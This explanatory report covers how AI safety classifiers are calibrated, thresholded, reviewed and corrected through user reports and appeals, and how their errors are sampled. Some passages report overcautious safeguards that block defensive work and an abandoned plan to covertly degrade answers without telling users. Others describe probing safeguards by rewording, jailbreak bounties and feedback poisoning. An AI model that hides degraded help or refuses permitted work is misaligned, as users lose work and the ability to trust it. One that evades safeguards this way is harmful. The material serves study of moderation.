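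Liu and colleagues fitted T on one small benchmark and applied it to the others. The average ECE for responses fell for eight of the nine guard models, but by no more than 3.3 percentage points, and MD-Judge's rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. The changes for prompts were even smaller, except for a drop of about two points for the first Llama Guard. Hu reduced ECE much more, by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0, but tested general-purpose models and used a different procedure. Hu fitted T on half of the texts and tested it on the other half, so both halves came from the same benchmarks. An operator can probably expect results like Hu's only with labelled examples from the service's own traffic.

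Contextual calibration needs no labelled texts. The operator gives the classifier an input with no content, such as a space, and treats any preference for one label as bias. Dividing each probability by the one for the blank input removes that bias. Llama Guard gives a blank prompt a 75.5% probability of being safe. Suppose it gives a real prompt 60% for "safe" and 40% for "unsafe". Dividing gives 0.60 / 0.755 = 0.79 and 0.40 / 0.245 = 1.63. Rescaling these to add up to 1 makes "unsafe" 67%, which changes the verdict from safe to unsafe.

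In Liu and colleagues' tests, this method lowered the average ECE on prompts for five of six guard models but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. On responses, it raised the average ECE for seven of nine models, and MD-Judge's almost tripled, to 33.3%. Liu and colleagues suggest that a classifier's output on a blank input is a poor measure of its bias on a long exchange.

They also tried estimating the bias from the average verdict on a whole batch of texts, which raised the average ECE on prompts for all six models. The average should be lopsided for a test set of only harmful prompts, or for live traffic that is 99.9% harmless, but this method treats a lopsided average as a fault in the classifier.

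### The threshold rule

Given a reliable probability p that a text is harmful, an operator can calculate when to block it. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Blocking is a mistake only if the text is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Allowing is a mistake only if the text is harmful, so its expected cost is p × C_FN. Blocking is cheaper when

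(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

and solving for p gives

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If missing a harmful text is as bad as blocking a harmless one, the threshold for blocking is 0.5. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99) = 0.01. About 99 in every 100 texts just above that threshold are harmless, but blocking them all is still better than allowing them all.

Severity enters the rule through C_FN, so an operator can reasonably block a 5% chance of nerve agent instructions and allow a 40% chance of a mild insult. C_FP depends on the response to a flag. A false alarm does less damage if the flagged user gets an answer from a less capable model instead of a refusal. In the example above, cutting C_FP to a quarter of its value lowers the threshold from 0.01 to about 0.0025.

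The rule is useful for checking whether a threshold makes sense, even though nobody can say exactly how bad it is to help someone build a weapon or to turn away a biologist. For example, an operator who leaves a weapons classifier at the default of 0.5 acts as though a miss were no worse than a false alarm.

The same costs can be used to compare whole classifiers. Hu uses the formula

cost = (1 − b) × f + b × λ × m

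where b is the base rate, f the false positive rate, m the share of harmful texts missed and λ the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. By this measure OLMo 2 7B, which misses more than half of harmful texts, is the best of Hu's models when harm is rare, because it raises the fewest false alarms. But Hu's comparison leaves out the option of flagging nothing. At a base rate of 0.1% and a λ of 99, OLMo costs about 0.15 per text and flagging nothing costs 0.099. The invented classifier from the first section, with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 0.5%, costs 0.015. When harm is this rare, a classifier that flags 10% of harmless traffic is worse than none, unless a miss is far more expensive than this example assumes.

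### How miscalibration spoils the rule

The rule works only if p is a real probability, and low thresholds are especially sensitive to errors. Hu's six general-purpose models needed temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0. Suppose a classifier needs a temperature of 5 and gives a text a score of 0.001. The raw score z is about −6.9. Dividing it by 5 gives −1.4, which corresponds to a corrected probability of 0.20. With a threshold of 0.01, an operator who trusted the score of 0.001 would allow the text, although one in five such texts would be harmful.

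A mismatch in base rates causes the opposite mistake. Most test sets are about half harmful, and a classifier that is well calibrated on such a set will greatly overstate the danger in live traffic. The correction is easiest with odds, which are p / (1 − p):

live odds = test odds × (live base odds / test base odds)

A score of 0.95 on a balanced test set means odds of 19 to 1 that a text is harmful. If one exchange in 1,000 is harmful in live traffic, the odds become 19 × (1 / 999), or 0.019, which is a probability of 1.9%. To block texts with at least a 1% real chance of being harmful, the operator would have to set the threshold on the original scores at about 0.91. A threshold of 0.01 would block texts whose real chance is as low as about 1 in 100,000. This correction assumes that harmful and harmless texts in live traffic resemble those in the test set, which is seldom quite true. LLaDA-Guard's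 score has the same limitation, since its formula treats safe and unsafe texts as equally common.

Overconfidence and a wrong base rate bias the scores in opposite directions here, but an operator can't count on them to cancel out. Checking the scores directly is slow because it takes many texts to find a few harmful ones. If scores near 0.01 are accurate, a sample of 1,000 such texts should contain about ten harmful ones, and by chance the number could easily be six or fifteen.

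### Thresholds from a target flag rate

Because of these difficulties, some developers choose a threshold without estimating probabilities. They decide what share of ordinary traffic the classifier may flag, then set the threshold to match. Cunningham and colleagues set several of Anthropic's classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. For 100,000 conversations, the threshold would be just below the hundredth-highest score.

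This method depends only on the order of the scores, so overconfidence doesn't affect it. It also makes comparisons between classifiers fair, since each gets the same allowance of flags and the better one stops more attacks. An operator can use it to predict how many users will see a block.

The prediction is only approximate. Three of Anthropic's systems that Cunningham and colleagues set this way refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of production traffic, all below the target, possibly because WildChat users ask about different things. A flag rate is also not quite a false positive rate, because a few of the flagged conversations may be harmful.

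The method also doesn't account for how much harm a missed attack would do. If attacks became ten times as common, or the main model became capable of doing far more damage, the threshold would stay the same until somebody reconsidered the 0.1%. For the first stage of their cascade, Cunningham and colleagues instead set the threshold by the share of known attacks it caught.

A threshold also applies only to the classifier version and instructions it was set for. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading its moderation model and warns that rules based on category scores may need recalibration. Small changes to the instructions can matter as much. When Hu swapped the letters for "flag" and "do not flag", Gemma 2 9B went from missing 6% of immoral actions in one benchmark to missing 46%.

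### A threshold for each category

A single threshold for all categories is convenient but hard to justify, because a missed suicide threat does more damage than a missed insult and classifiers are better at some categories than others. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the area under the precision–recall curve for each category of its moderation model, including 0.95 for sexual content, 0.84 for self-harm, 0.67 for self-harm instructions and 0.64 for threatening harassment.

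An operator can find a threshold that catches most sexual content with few false alarms. No threshold does both for threatening harassment, so the operator has to choose between missing threats and flagging many harmless messages. Missing a threat is also more serious than missing most other harassment. Part of the gap between the two categories may come from how rare threatening harassment is in the test data, because this measure tends to fall when there are fewer harmful examples.

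False positives from separate thresholds also add up. If each of 12 categories flags 0.1% of harmless texts, together they could flag up to 1.2%, depending on how much the flags overlap. An operator who can accept only 0.1% in total has to divide that allowance among the categories.

### A middle band for review

With two thresholds, an operator can allow content with low scores, block content with high ones and send the rest to a human reviewer. Suppose that each review carries a loss of C_R and that the reviewer is always right. Review then has a lower expected loss than allowing when p is above C_R / C_FN, and a lower expected loss than blocking when p is below 1 − C_R / C_FP. If the loss is 1 for a false alarm, 99 for a miss and 0.2 for a review, the operator should send content to review when p is between about 0.002 and 0.8.

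This band is far from symmetrical around 0.5. An operator who sent reviewers only scores between 0.4 and 0.6 would treat the two mistakes as equally serious. The band narrows as reviews become more expensive, and it disappears when a review costs about as much as a false alarm. Reviewers also make mistakes, so the band is less valuable than this calculation suggests.

Human review helps more when the classifier's mistakes have low confidence. Hu simulated sending the least confident half of all verdicts to a person. For Gemma 2 9B, the error rate among the remaining verdicts fell from 17% to 8%. For OLMo 2 7B, it fell only from 32% to 25%, because many of its mistakes had high confidence. Temperature scaling cannot fix this because it doesn't change how the verdicts rank by confidence.

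In a live chat, a person usually can't read the exchange before the user expects an answer, so exchanges that score in the middle band go to a slower classifier or a less capable model, and people review some of them afterwards. OpenAI tells developers to treat its moderation scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block, and suggests using them for routing and review queues. It also points out that a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful content, so blocking every flagged response would block some refusals.

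### Anthropic's safety margin

When a miss is much worse than a false alarm, the threshold rule leads to blocking some requests that are probably harmless. An operator can create this safety margin by lowering the threshold or by labelling borderline requests as harmful in the training data. Anthropic says that under its margin for cybersecurity, a request has to look "very clearly safe" to get through, but it does not give the threshold or say how much worse it considers a miss than a false alarm.

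Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for its earlier models. The margin covers much of the low-risk dual-use category and some plainly defensive work, such as debugging. Anthropic does not intend to block this defensive work and says any blocks are likely to be false positives caused by the margin.

The argument for a wide margin weakens as other models catch up, because a block then protects less but hinders defenders just as much. A wide margin also most affects people whose daily work resembles an attack, such as penetration testers. An average flag rate of 0.05% or 0.1% doesn't measure how often the classifier interrupts them.

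Anthropic can reduce both kinds of mistake at once only by improving the classifier or redrawing its categories, as it did for biology in August 2026. In the meantime, a user whose request falls within the margin sees the same notice as a user whose request the classifier misread, and cannot tell which happened.

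## How people report wrong classifications

Users can complain about a block even if they don't know whether the classifier misread the request or followed its rules. Operators collect these complaints through buttons, forms and public forums. Operators mostly hear about false positives, because these interrupt users' work. A false negative often gives users the harmful answer they wanted, so they have no reason to report it.

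The hypothetical service from the first section produces 4,995 false positives and 100 false negatives in 1,000,000 exchanges. If users reported 2% of each, the operator would receive about 100 reports of wrongly flagged text and two of missed harm. In practice, users would probably report even fewer of the false negatives. An operator who relied on reports alone would keep loosening the classifier, even if each false negative did far more damage than a false positive.

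### Who reports what

| Channel | Who uses it | What it can reveal | What it rarely reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback button on a flag | The flagged user | False positives | Missed harm, or flags the user cannot see |
| Report button on an answer | A user who got an unwelcome answer | Harmful responses that passed | Harmful help the user wanted |
| Appeal form | People with a warning or ban | Wrong penalties | Single flags, missed harm |
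| Developer's correction | Companies that build on the service | Both errors, if they check unflagged text too | Errors outside their own product |
| Public bug tracker | Mostly programmers | False positives that many users share | Missed harm, anything confidential |
| Expert consultation | Specialists the operator invites | Badly drawn category rules | How often the classifier misapplies a rule |
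| Bug bounty | Testers paid to find weaknesses | Harm that gets through under attack | False positives, everyday misses |

A feedback button is the easiest way to report a wrong classification, but the user may have little information to include. OffSeq's *Fable 5 is unusable at this point* reproduces a user's post containing the notice that Anthropic showed when a classifier flagged a Fable 5 session. According to the notice, safety measures had "flagged something in this session". The notice also included the name of the replacement model and a feedback command, but not the category or passage that was flagged. The flagged text may even have come from an attached file.

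Anthropic asks Fable users for feedback if a blocked request seems unrelated to the restricted topics, or if their legitimate work on those topics keeps getting blocked. The first kind of report points to a false positive. The second may be a complaint about the rules, since Anthropic deliberately restricts much dual-use biology. Anthropic has to separate the two because retraining the classifier on the existing rules won't satisfy a virologist who objects to those rules.

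People can also report harm that a classifier missed. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, lists an email address and a button in the product for reporting harmful, biased or inaccurate Claude answers. These work best when the answer upset the person who received it or when someone else, such as a parent, reads the conversation, because a user who asked for malware and got it won't report it. People also have to be able to find and use these reporting tools. *ChatGPT's reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns* (Brandstätter, 2025) covers field research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which judged ChatGPT's reporting system to be below baseline expectations.

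Developers who build on a model often receive complaints they can't resolve. In *We are unable to complete this request because it was blocked*, a thread on the Cursor code editor's forum, a user posted the identifier of a request that Anthropic's safety systems had blocked. The reply mentioned another user whose game project had apparently run into trouble because of words like "explode". Cursor can pass on the identifier, but only Anthropic can look up what its classifier did.

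A public bug tracker lets users see whether others have the same problem. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* counts more than 30 reports in April 2026 on the tracker for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Users complained of blocked prompts in Russian, blocked teaching material on cybersecurity and approved exemptions that did not work through the API, the interface for developers. Several reports about one language can suggest that the classifier handles it badly, but 30 posts don't show how often the classifier is wrong. A public tracker is also a bad place to report missed harm, because the post would show others how to get past the classifier.

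Experts can find mistakes in the rules that affect every user in their field. For instance, a biologist may notice that a rule covers routine laboratory work. Their feedback doesn't help when the operator restricts the work on purpose. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research because it still falls back when asked about virology, toxicology and molecular design. In cybersecurity, where the classifier often lacks information about who is asking, professionals can apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) for less blocking. Anthropic aims to answer within seven business days. Approval helps the applicant but doesn't correct the classifier for anyone else.

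Bug bounties pay people to find missed harm. Anthropic runs private ones through the company HackerOne and also has a public form for reporting security vulnerabilities. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic ran an external bounty in which testers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Such results show how hard the classifier is to defeat on purpose, but they are little help in estimating how often it misses an ordinary message from someone in crisis, because bounty testers aren't looking for that.

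### Appeals and reversals

An appeal challenges an account penalty, which may result from many flags or none. Banned users can appeal to Anthropic through a form that they must log in to open. Members of a paused organisation can request a review, and people who think a warning was a mistake can email the company. Anthropic also publishes account ban totals every six months.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Share of appeals that succeeded |
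|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The success rate of appeals was 4.2% in Anthropic's first reported period and lowest in early 2025, when Anthropic also banned the fewest accounts. Bans later rose almost eightfold from 1.45 million in late 2025, and the success rate tripled. This could mean that Anthropic banned more people by mistake, that its reviewers became more lenient, or both. The percentages are approximate because some appeals concern bans from an earlier period.

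Few banned users appeal, so the number of wrong bans is highly uncertain. If every wrongly banned user in the first half of 2026 appealed and won, there were 42,000 wrong bans, or 0.37% of the total. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, there were about 1.2 million. Anthropic's totals also leave out feedback on individual flags, so they can't be used to estimate a classifier's false positive rate.

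### What a usable report contains

An engineer can do little with a report that says only "this was blocked by mistake". The table shows what a useful report contains, with an invented example.

| Item | Example | Why the operator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Text | A question about weakened viruses in vaccines, with a lecture handout | The reviewer has to read everything the classifier read |
| Category | Biology | It identifies the rule to check |
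| Score and threshold | 0.62, with a threshold of 0.50 | A narrow mistake may need a different remedy from a confident one |
| Classifier version | The version running that day | A later version may no longer make the mistake |
| Action taken | Fallback to another model | It shows what the mistake cost the user |
| Reporter's reason | "This is school material" | It helps separate a misreading from a dispute about the rule |

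Users usually can't see the classifier's score or version, so the operator's software has to attach them to the report. A request identifier is enough if the operator has kept the records. For appeals against warnings and account closures, OpenAI asks for the user and organisation identifiers, relevant account activity and the reason the decision was a mistake. A reviewer would still need to find the classifier's output in OpenAI's logs.

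A report should keep the user's choice of category separate from the reviewer's. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* says that content sometimes breaks a different rule from the one the reporter selected. OpenAI acts on the category its reviewers find, but its published table of notices uses the reporter's category. Anyone who read that table as a list of confirmed violations would get some of the categories wrong and count reports that reviewers rejected.

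The version matters because a classifier can change without notice. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's Jigsaw unit retrained its comment-scoring service without version numbers that users could select. When other researchers rescored a public set of prompts, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. An engineer who tested an old complaint on the new model could easily conclude that the user had been wrong.

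### Privacy and data retention

The text is the most useful part of a report and also the most private. Anthropic requires all traffic to its most capable models, including Fable 5, to be kept for 30 days, partly to find and reduce false positives. In its launch post, Anthropic promised business customers that it would not use this data to train new Claude models or for anything unrelated to safety, and that it would log every time a person accessed the data. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reports that Anthropic can keep prompts and answers for up to two years if it flags a policy violation.

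These retention periods make missed harm harder to investigate than false positives. An unflagged exchange is normally deleted after 30 days, so if someone discovers in the sixth week that it was harmful, the operator may no longer have a copy. A flagged exchange may still be available more than a year later.

Some customers don't allow any retention of their prompts and responses. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 because of its retention requirement, according to The Decoder, while other Claude models were used there under zero-retention agreements. Under such an agreement, the operator can't look up a disputed text, and the customer may not be allowed to send it. Law firms and hospitals may therefore submit few reports even if classifiers often misclassify their work.

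Anthropic's program for security professionals requires data retention and human review of flags by default, but organisations that already have an exemption for its most capable models can take part without retention. Anthropic is also preparing to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control, which could preserve the evidence for an investigation without giving Anthropic a permanent copy.

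### The dispute over invisible safeguards

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 with fallbacks for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. It promised to tell users each time a fallback occurred. The model's system card, a 319-page document of safety disclosures, described another restriction. Goldman (2026) explains in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Fable 5 would still answer requests about building frontier AI models, but Anthropic would deliberately weaken the answers without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

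Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access for his work in this hidden way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and argued that it strengthened the case that labs use safety as a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected to the restriction itself, because Anthropic could keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Former Anthropic employees and safety experts who usually agree with the company also objected.

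Anthropic reversed the policy the next day and apologised: "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and API developers would receive a reason for each refusal. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* reproduces the company's announcement, which lists three ways to give feedback: a command in Claude Code, a thumbs-down on the fallback in Anthropic's apps, and an appeal form for API requests.

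Anthropic kept the restriction. Its terms prohibit customers from using its models to create competing AI systems. The company also cited national security, telling Quiroz-Gutierrez that it did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries optimise their chips (*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, 2026). The programmer Simon Willison welcomed the new visibility but thought Anthropic should have dropped this category of refusals.

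*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's technical argument for hiding the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until the notice no longer appears. The classifier then has to catch the rewordings too, so it takes longer to build and tends to flag more harmless requests. People can't learn the boundary of a hidden safeguard as easily, so Anthropic can target it more narrowly. The company said it hid the safeguard so that it could release the model quickly with very few false positives.

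The argument about probing is sound, and when Anthropic changed course, it warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. But the critics wanted to know when a tool wouldn't do what they asked. Invisible safeguards also leave users without evidence for a complaint. A researcher who received a weakened answer by mistake would probably have blamed the model or the prompt, so outsiders had no good way to check Anthropic's claim that there would be few false positives.

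Operators can make probing harder without hiding the flag, for instance by leaving the category or the passage out of the notice. This also makes reports less useful. By September 2026, Anthropic was charging for some requests that it blocked before any output, including those about frontier AI development, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. Wrongly blocked users are charged too, but Anthropic limits the charge to the categories where it believes false positives are rarest.

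### Corrections to Perspective and on Wikipedia

Perspective API, Jigsaw's comment-scoring service, lets developers submit the score they think a comment should have. Google's reference for this method lists fields for the comment, its context, the proposed scores, the language and the community the comment came from, but none for the classifier version. Developers can correct scores that are too low or too high, so the method can collect both false negatives and false positives. The community field allows for separate models where groups have different norms.

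Google describes these corrections as a way to improve Perspective over time, and lets developers ask it to delete comments after scoring them. But because Jigsaw retrained the service without announcing it, a developer would have struggled to tell whether a correction had any effect. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets December 31, 2026 as the last day of service, with no direct help for users moving to another tool.

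Wikipedia volunteers collect reports of false positives from ClueBot NG, a program that automatically undoes edits it classifies as vandalism. According to the program's documentation on Wikipedia, each report goes from submission through review to a final decision. Reviewers can add the edit to the dataset as constructive, add it as vandalism if the program was right, or leave it out.

During ClueBot NG's trial on Wikipedia, an editor objected that new users would find the reporting process daunting and that most people whose edits were wrongly reverted would never use it. The reply, recorded in *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2*, was that the program's 0.25% false positive rate did not depend on reports, because it was calculated from random edits that people had checked. AI services can also measure their error rates by reviewing samples of their traffic.

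Levonian, Halfaker and Terveen (2024) observe in *ORES-Inspect* that most feedback on Wikipedia's classifiers comes from someone who noticed a single bad prediction while doing other work. Their tool helps editors look for patterns in the mistakes made by ORES, a service that scores how likely an edit is to be damaging. It selects edits that ORES rated harmless but the community undid, which should include many false negatives, and edits that ORES rated damaging but nobody undid within a year, which should include many false positives. The tool draws on 35.6 million edits from 2019.

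AI services have no direct equivalent to Wikipedia's edit review, because conversations are private and no community of editors corrects them. Even on Wikipedia, editors' decisions are an imperfect check on ORES scores, because the scores influence which edits people undo. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Save ORES-guided edit-review decision data to improve accuracy of ORES models* (2016), a developer recalls a warning that this feedback loop made such decisions unsuitable for direct use in training, although stored false positives would still be useful.

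### Complaint rights in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act gives people a legal right to challenge some moderation decisions. Users have appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Independent settlement bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. People who pursue a dispute that far probably have stronger cases than most, so neither percentage is an error rate for all decisions.

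One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, also accepts complaints about harmful content that a platform left up. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) lists the services it covers: Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. People can report missed harm on these services because they see what others post, but in a private conversation with an AI model, usually only the user sees the answer.

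According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), the Act covers some aspects of Claude.ai but not others. OpenAI includes ChatGPT in its own report and lets users challenge "certain moderation decisions" through its complaint system. Neither company specifies in its report that users can contest a single blocked prompt.

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which brings stricter duties from January 2027. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) think it is unclear how far these duties apply to conversations that don't involve a web search. They expect independent audits and data access for approved researchers. If that access covers the relevant parts of ChatGPT, it could help researchers find wrong classifications that nobody reported.

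### Skewed and dishonest reports

The people who report errors aren't representative of everyone who experiences them. Programmers know how to use a bug tracker and a paying company can call its account manager, but a teenager in distress may do neither. Language can also discourage people from reporting. In *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, OpenAI asks people to write in English where possible, although it translates other languages. An operator that receives few complaints in Finnish therefore can't conclude that its classifier works well in Finnish.

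One persistent user can also send more reports than a hundred others. Counting affected accounts as well as reports helps correct for this, but it still leaves out people who never report.

Some people lie in their reports. A person who wants harmful help has a reason to call a correct block a mistake, and groups can coordinate false reports. *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (2017) warned that Perspective's open feedback could expose it to poisoning, in which false corrections train a classifier to make errors. In the invented service, if users reported 2% of the 4,995 false positives, they would file about 100 honest complaints. If they also disputed 20% of the 900 correct flags, they would add 180 unfounded complaints, and 64% of all complaints would be wrong.

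Operators can reduce this risk by using complaints only to choose what to review, and having someone label each item independently of the reporter's opinion. They can also limit how much one account or a sudden burst of similar reports influences the training data. These limits also reduce the influence of honest users when a real new fault prompts many similar complaints in one day.

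## How an operator chooses what to have reviewed

An operator whose reviewers read only flagged texts and user complaints will learn almost nothing about the harm its classifier misses. In the hypothetical service from the first section, reviewers who read every flagged exchange would find all the false positives but none of the 100 false negatives. Recall calculated from those exchanges alone would be 100%, however much harm the classifier had missed.

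Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) illustrates it with bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant will fail to appear only if the judge releases them, so the cases with known outcomes aren't a random sample. According to D'Amour (2025) in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the core difficulty is that the evaluation data come from the decision system people are trying to improve.

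The problem also affects retraining. If the operator adds only reviewed flags to the training data, 85% of the new labels in this example will be "harmless". The new classifier will probably flag fewer texts, but it will have no new examples of the harm that the old one missed.

An operator can have an unflagged exchange reviewed as long as it still has a copy, whereas a court can't observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. The operator also needs to know how each text came to be reviewed. According to *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023), researchers can correct a skewed sample if they have recorded the factors that influenced both the selection and the outcome, but not if some of those factors are unknown. When software picks texts at random or by score, the operator knows each text's chance of selection. But whether a user complains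 depends on their patience, language and motive, which the operator can't measure.

### OpenAI's three streams

Active learning means using the current classifier to choose which texts people should label next. Markov and colleagues describe the version that OpenAI used in 2022:

1. Draw a large random sample of real traffic and mask personal information.
2. Score every text in it with the latest classifier.
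3. Select texts in three parallel streams: some at random, some at random from those that score above a threshold in a category, and some with scores closest to 0.5.
4. Combine the streams and adjust the mix for variety.
5. Have people label the selected texts, retrain the classifier and start again.

The high-score stream supplies most of the harmful examples, along with false positives. The classifier can learn the most from texts in the stream near 0.5, because a score of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the training loss whichever label is right, while a correct score of 0.99 adds only 0.01. Neither stream is likely to include a harmful text that the classifier scores at 0.01, so the operator needs the random stream to find these confident misses. The random stream also keeps part of the training data similar to real traffic.

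To make the sample more varied, OpenAI grouped the texts by metadata and weighted each group by the square root of its size. If the groups were customers, one with 10,000 texts would get ten times the weight of one with 100, instead of a hundred times. OpenAI also changed the balance between the streams over time, depending on which categories it most wanted to improve.

### What the 2022 experiment found

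Markov and colleagues compared active learning with purely random selection. Both started with 6,000 labelled examples from public data. In each of three rounds, the team trained a classifier, used it to score 500,000 texts from OpenAI's traffic, and had people label about 2,000 of them. About 40% of the texts chosen by active learning were undesired, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random.

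| Category | Random selection | Active learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 |
| Hateful content | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 |
| Hateful content with threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |

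The difference matters most for rare categories. If the percentages cover all three rounds, labeling about 6,000 samples yielded roughly 40 examples of hateful threats with active learning and two with random selection. Two examples are too few to train on, and so small a count makes the ratio of 22.3 very uncertain. After three rounds, active learning had improved the classifier more than random selection in every category. Markov and colleagues report an improvement of up to tenfold for rare categories.

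These results are from 2022, when the classifier started with little training relevant to the traffic it had to classify. A current guard model starts with much more, so the gain may now be smaller. The experiment tested the three streams only together, so it doesn't show how an operator should divide labels among them.

Yan (2023) reports in *Content Moderation & Fraud Detection* that the delivery company DoorDash selected items with scores near 0.5 for review to improve recall. To improve precision, it looked for items similar to those on which the model and the annotator had disagreed. Because only about one item in 1,000 was relevant, Meta first searched for the nearest neighbours of known positive examples, then applied active learning to that smaller pool. Searching this way reduces the number of labels needed but is unlikely to find harms unlike the known examples.

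### Fewer expert labels at Google

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes a newer method from Google's advertising team. A language model first labels a large set of ads using a written description of the content to find, such as clickbait. Software then clusters the ads labeled "clickbait" and those labeled "benign" separately. Where two clusters overlap, the software picks pairs of very similar ads with different labels and sends them to experts. At least one label in each pair may well be wrong. If there are too many pairs to review, the software first sends those that cover more of the range of ads.

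The team randomly splits the experts' labels in half, fine-tunes the model on one half and measures its agreement with the experts on the other. It repeats this until the model agrees with the experts as closely as they agree with each other, or until the model stops improving. In the tests, the models always stopped improving before they reached that level of agreement.

Krause and Chang compared this method with training on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. The new method trained on about 400 expert labels for an easier task and 250 for a harder one. The table shows each model's agreement with experts, measured by kappa.

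| Model and task | 100,000 crowd labels | 250–400 expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The larger model improved substantially, and the smaller one did about as well with a tiny fraction of the labels. Better selection is one possible reason, but the labels also came from experts instead of crowd workers, whose agreement with the experts was only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. About 40% of the selected ads were positive, compared with about 5% of the crowd-labelled ones. A fairer test of the selection method would have had the same experts label a few hundred random ads. The test ads also came from the selection process, so the scores measure performance on confusing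 ads rather than ordinary ones.

### When active learning adds little

Active learning doesn't always beat random selection. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. They first had a language model remove comments on other topics, which cut the pool from 277,902 comments to 25,974. They then tested four active learning strategies, each adding 50 labels a round for ten rounds, and none reliably beat random selection.

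The filter had already raised the proportion of hostile comments. GPT-5.2 labelled 21.8% of the remaining comments hostile, so even a random sample of 530 would contain more than 100 examples. Hakimi and colleagues caution that their result may not apply to an operator searching unfiltered traffic for a much rarer harm, such as one that occurs once in 1,000 exchanges.

A filter can also exclude hostile comments without anyone noticing. The researchers checked for this by having GPT-5.2 label 500 of the excluded comments, and it found none that were hostile. But the true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or 1,500 hostile comments among the 252,000 excluded. GPT-5.2 could also have overlooked the same comments as the filter.

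Careful selection matters less when a model can label examples cheaply. Hakimi and colleagues paid $28 for GPT-5.2 to label the whole filtered pool, while 530 human labels cost $44. On three of the four underlying models they tested, training on the large GPT-5.2-labeled set worked better than training on 3,800 human labels, which cost $316.

However, classifiers trained on model labels were more confident when they were wrong than those trained on human labels. With human labels, 2–14% of errors had a confidence above 90%. The range was 11–30% with GPT-5.2's labels and 21–39% with labels from Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. An operator who uses cheaper model labels and sends only low-confidence verdicts to reviewers would therefore miss more errors, which makes it more important to review a random sample of verdicts as well.

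### Estimating recall from a random sample

To estimate recall, an operator needs to review both flagged and unflagged texts. Suppose a service flags 5,000 of 1,000,000 texts. Reviewers read 500 of the flagged texts and find 100 harmful. They also read 2,000 of the 995,000 unflagged texts and find one harmful.

- Harmful texts flagged: 100 / 500 × 5,000 = 1,000
- Harmful texts missed: 1 / 2,000 × 995,000 ≈ 498
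- Recall: 1,000 / (1,000 + 498) ≈ 67%

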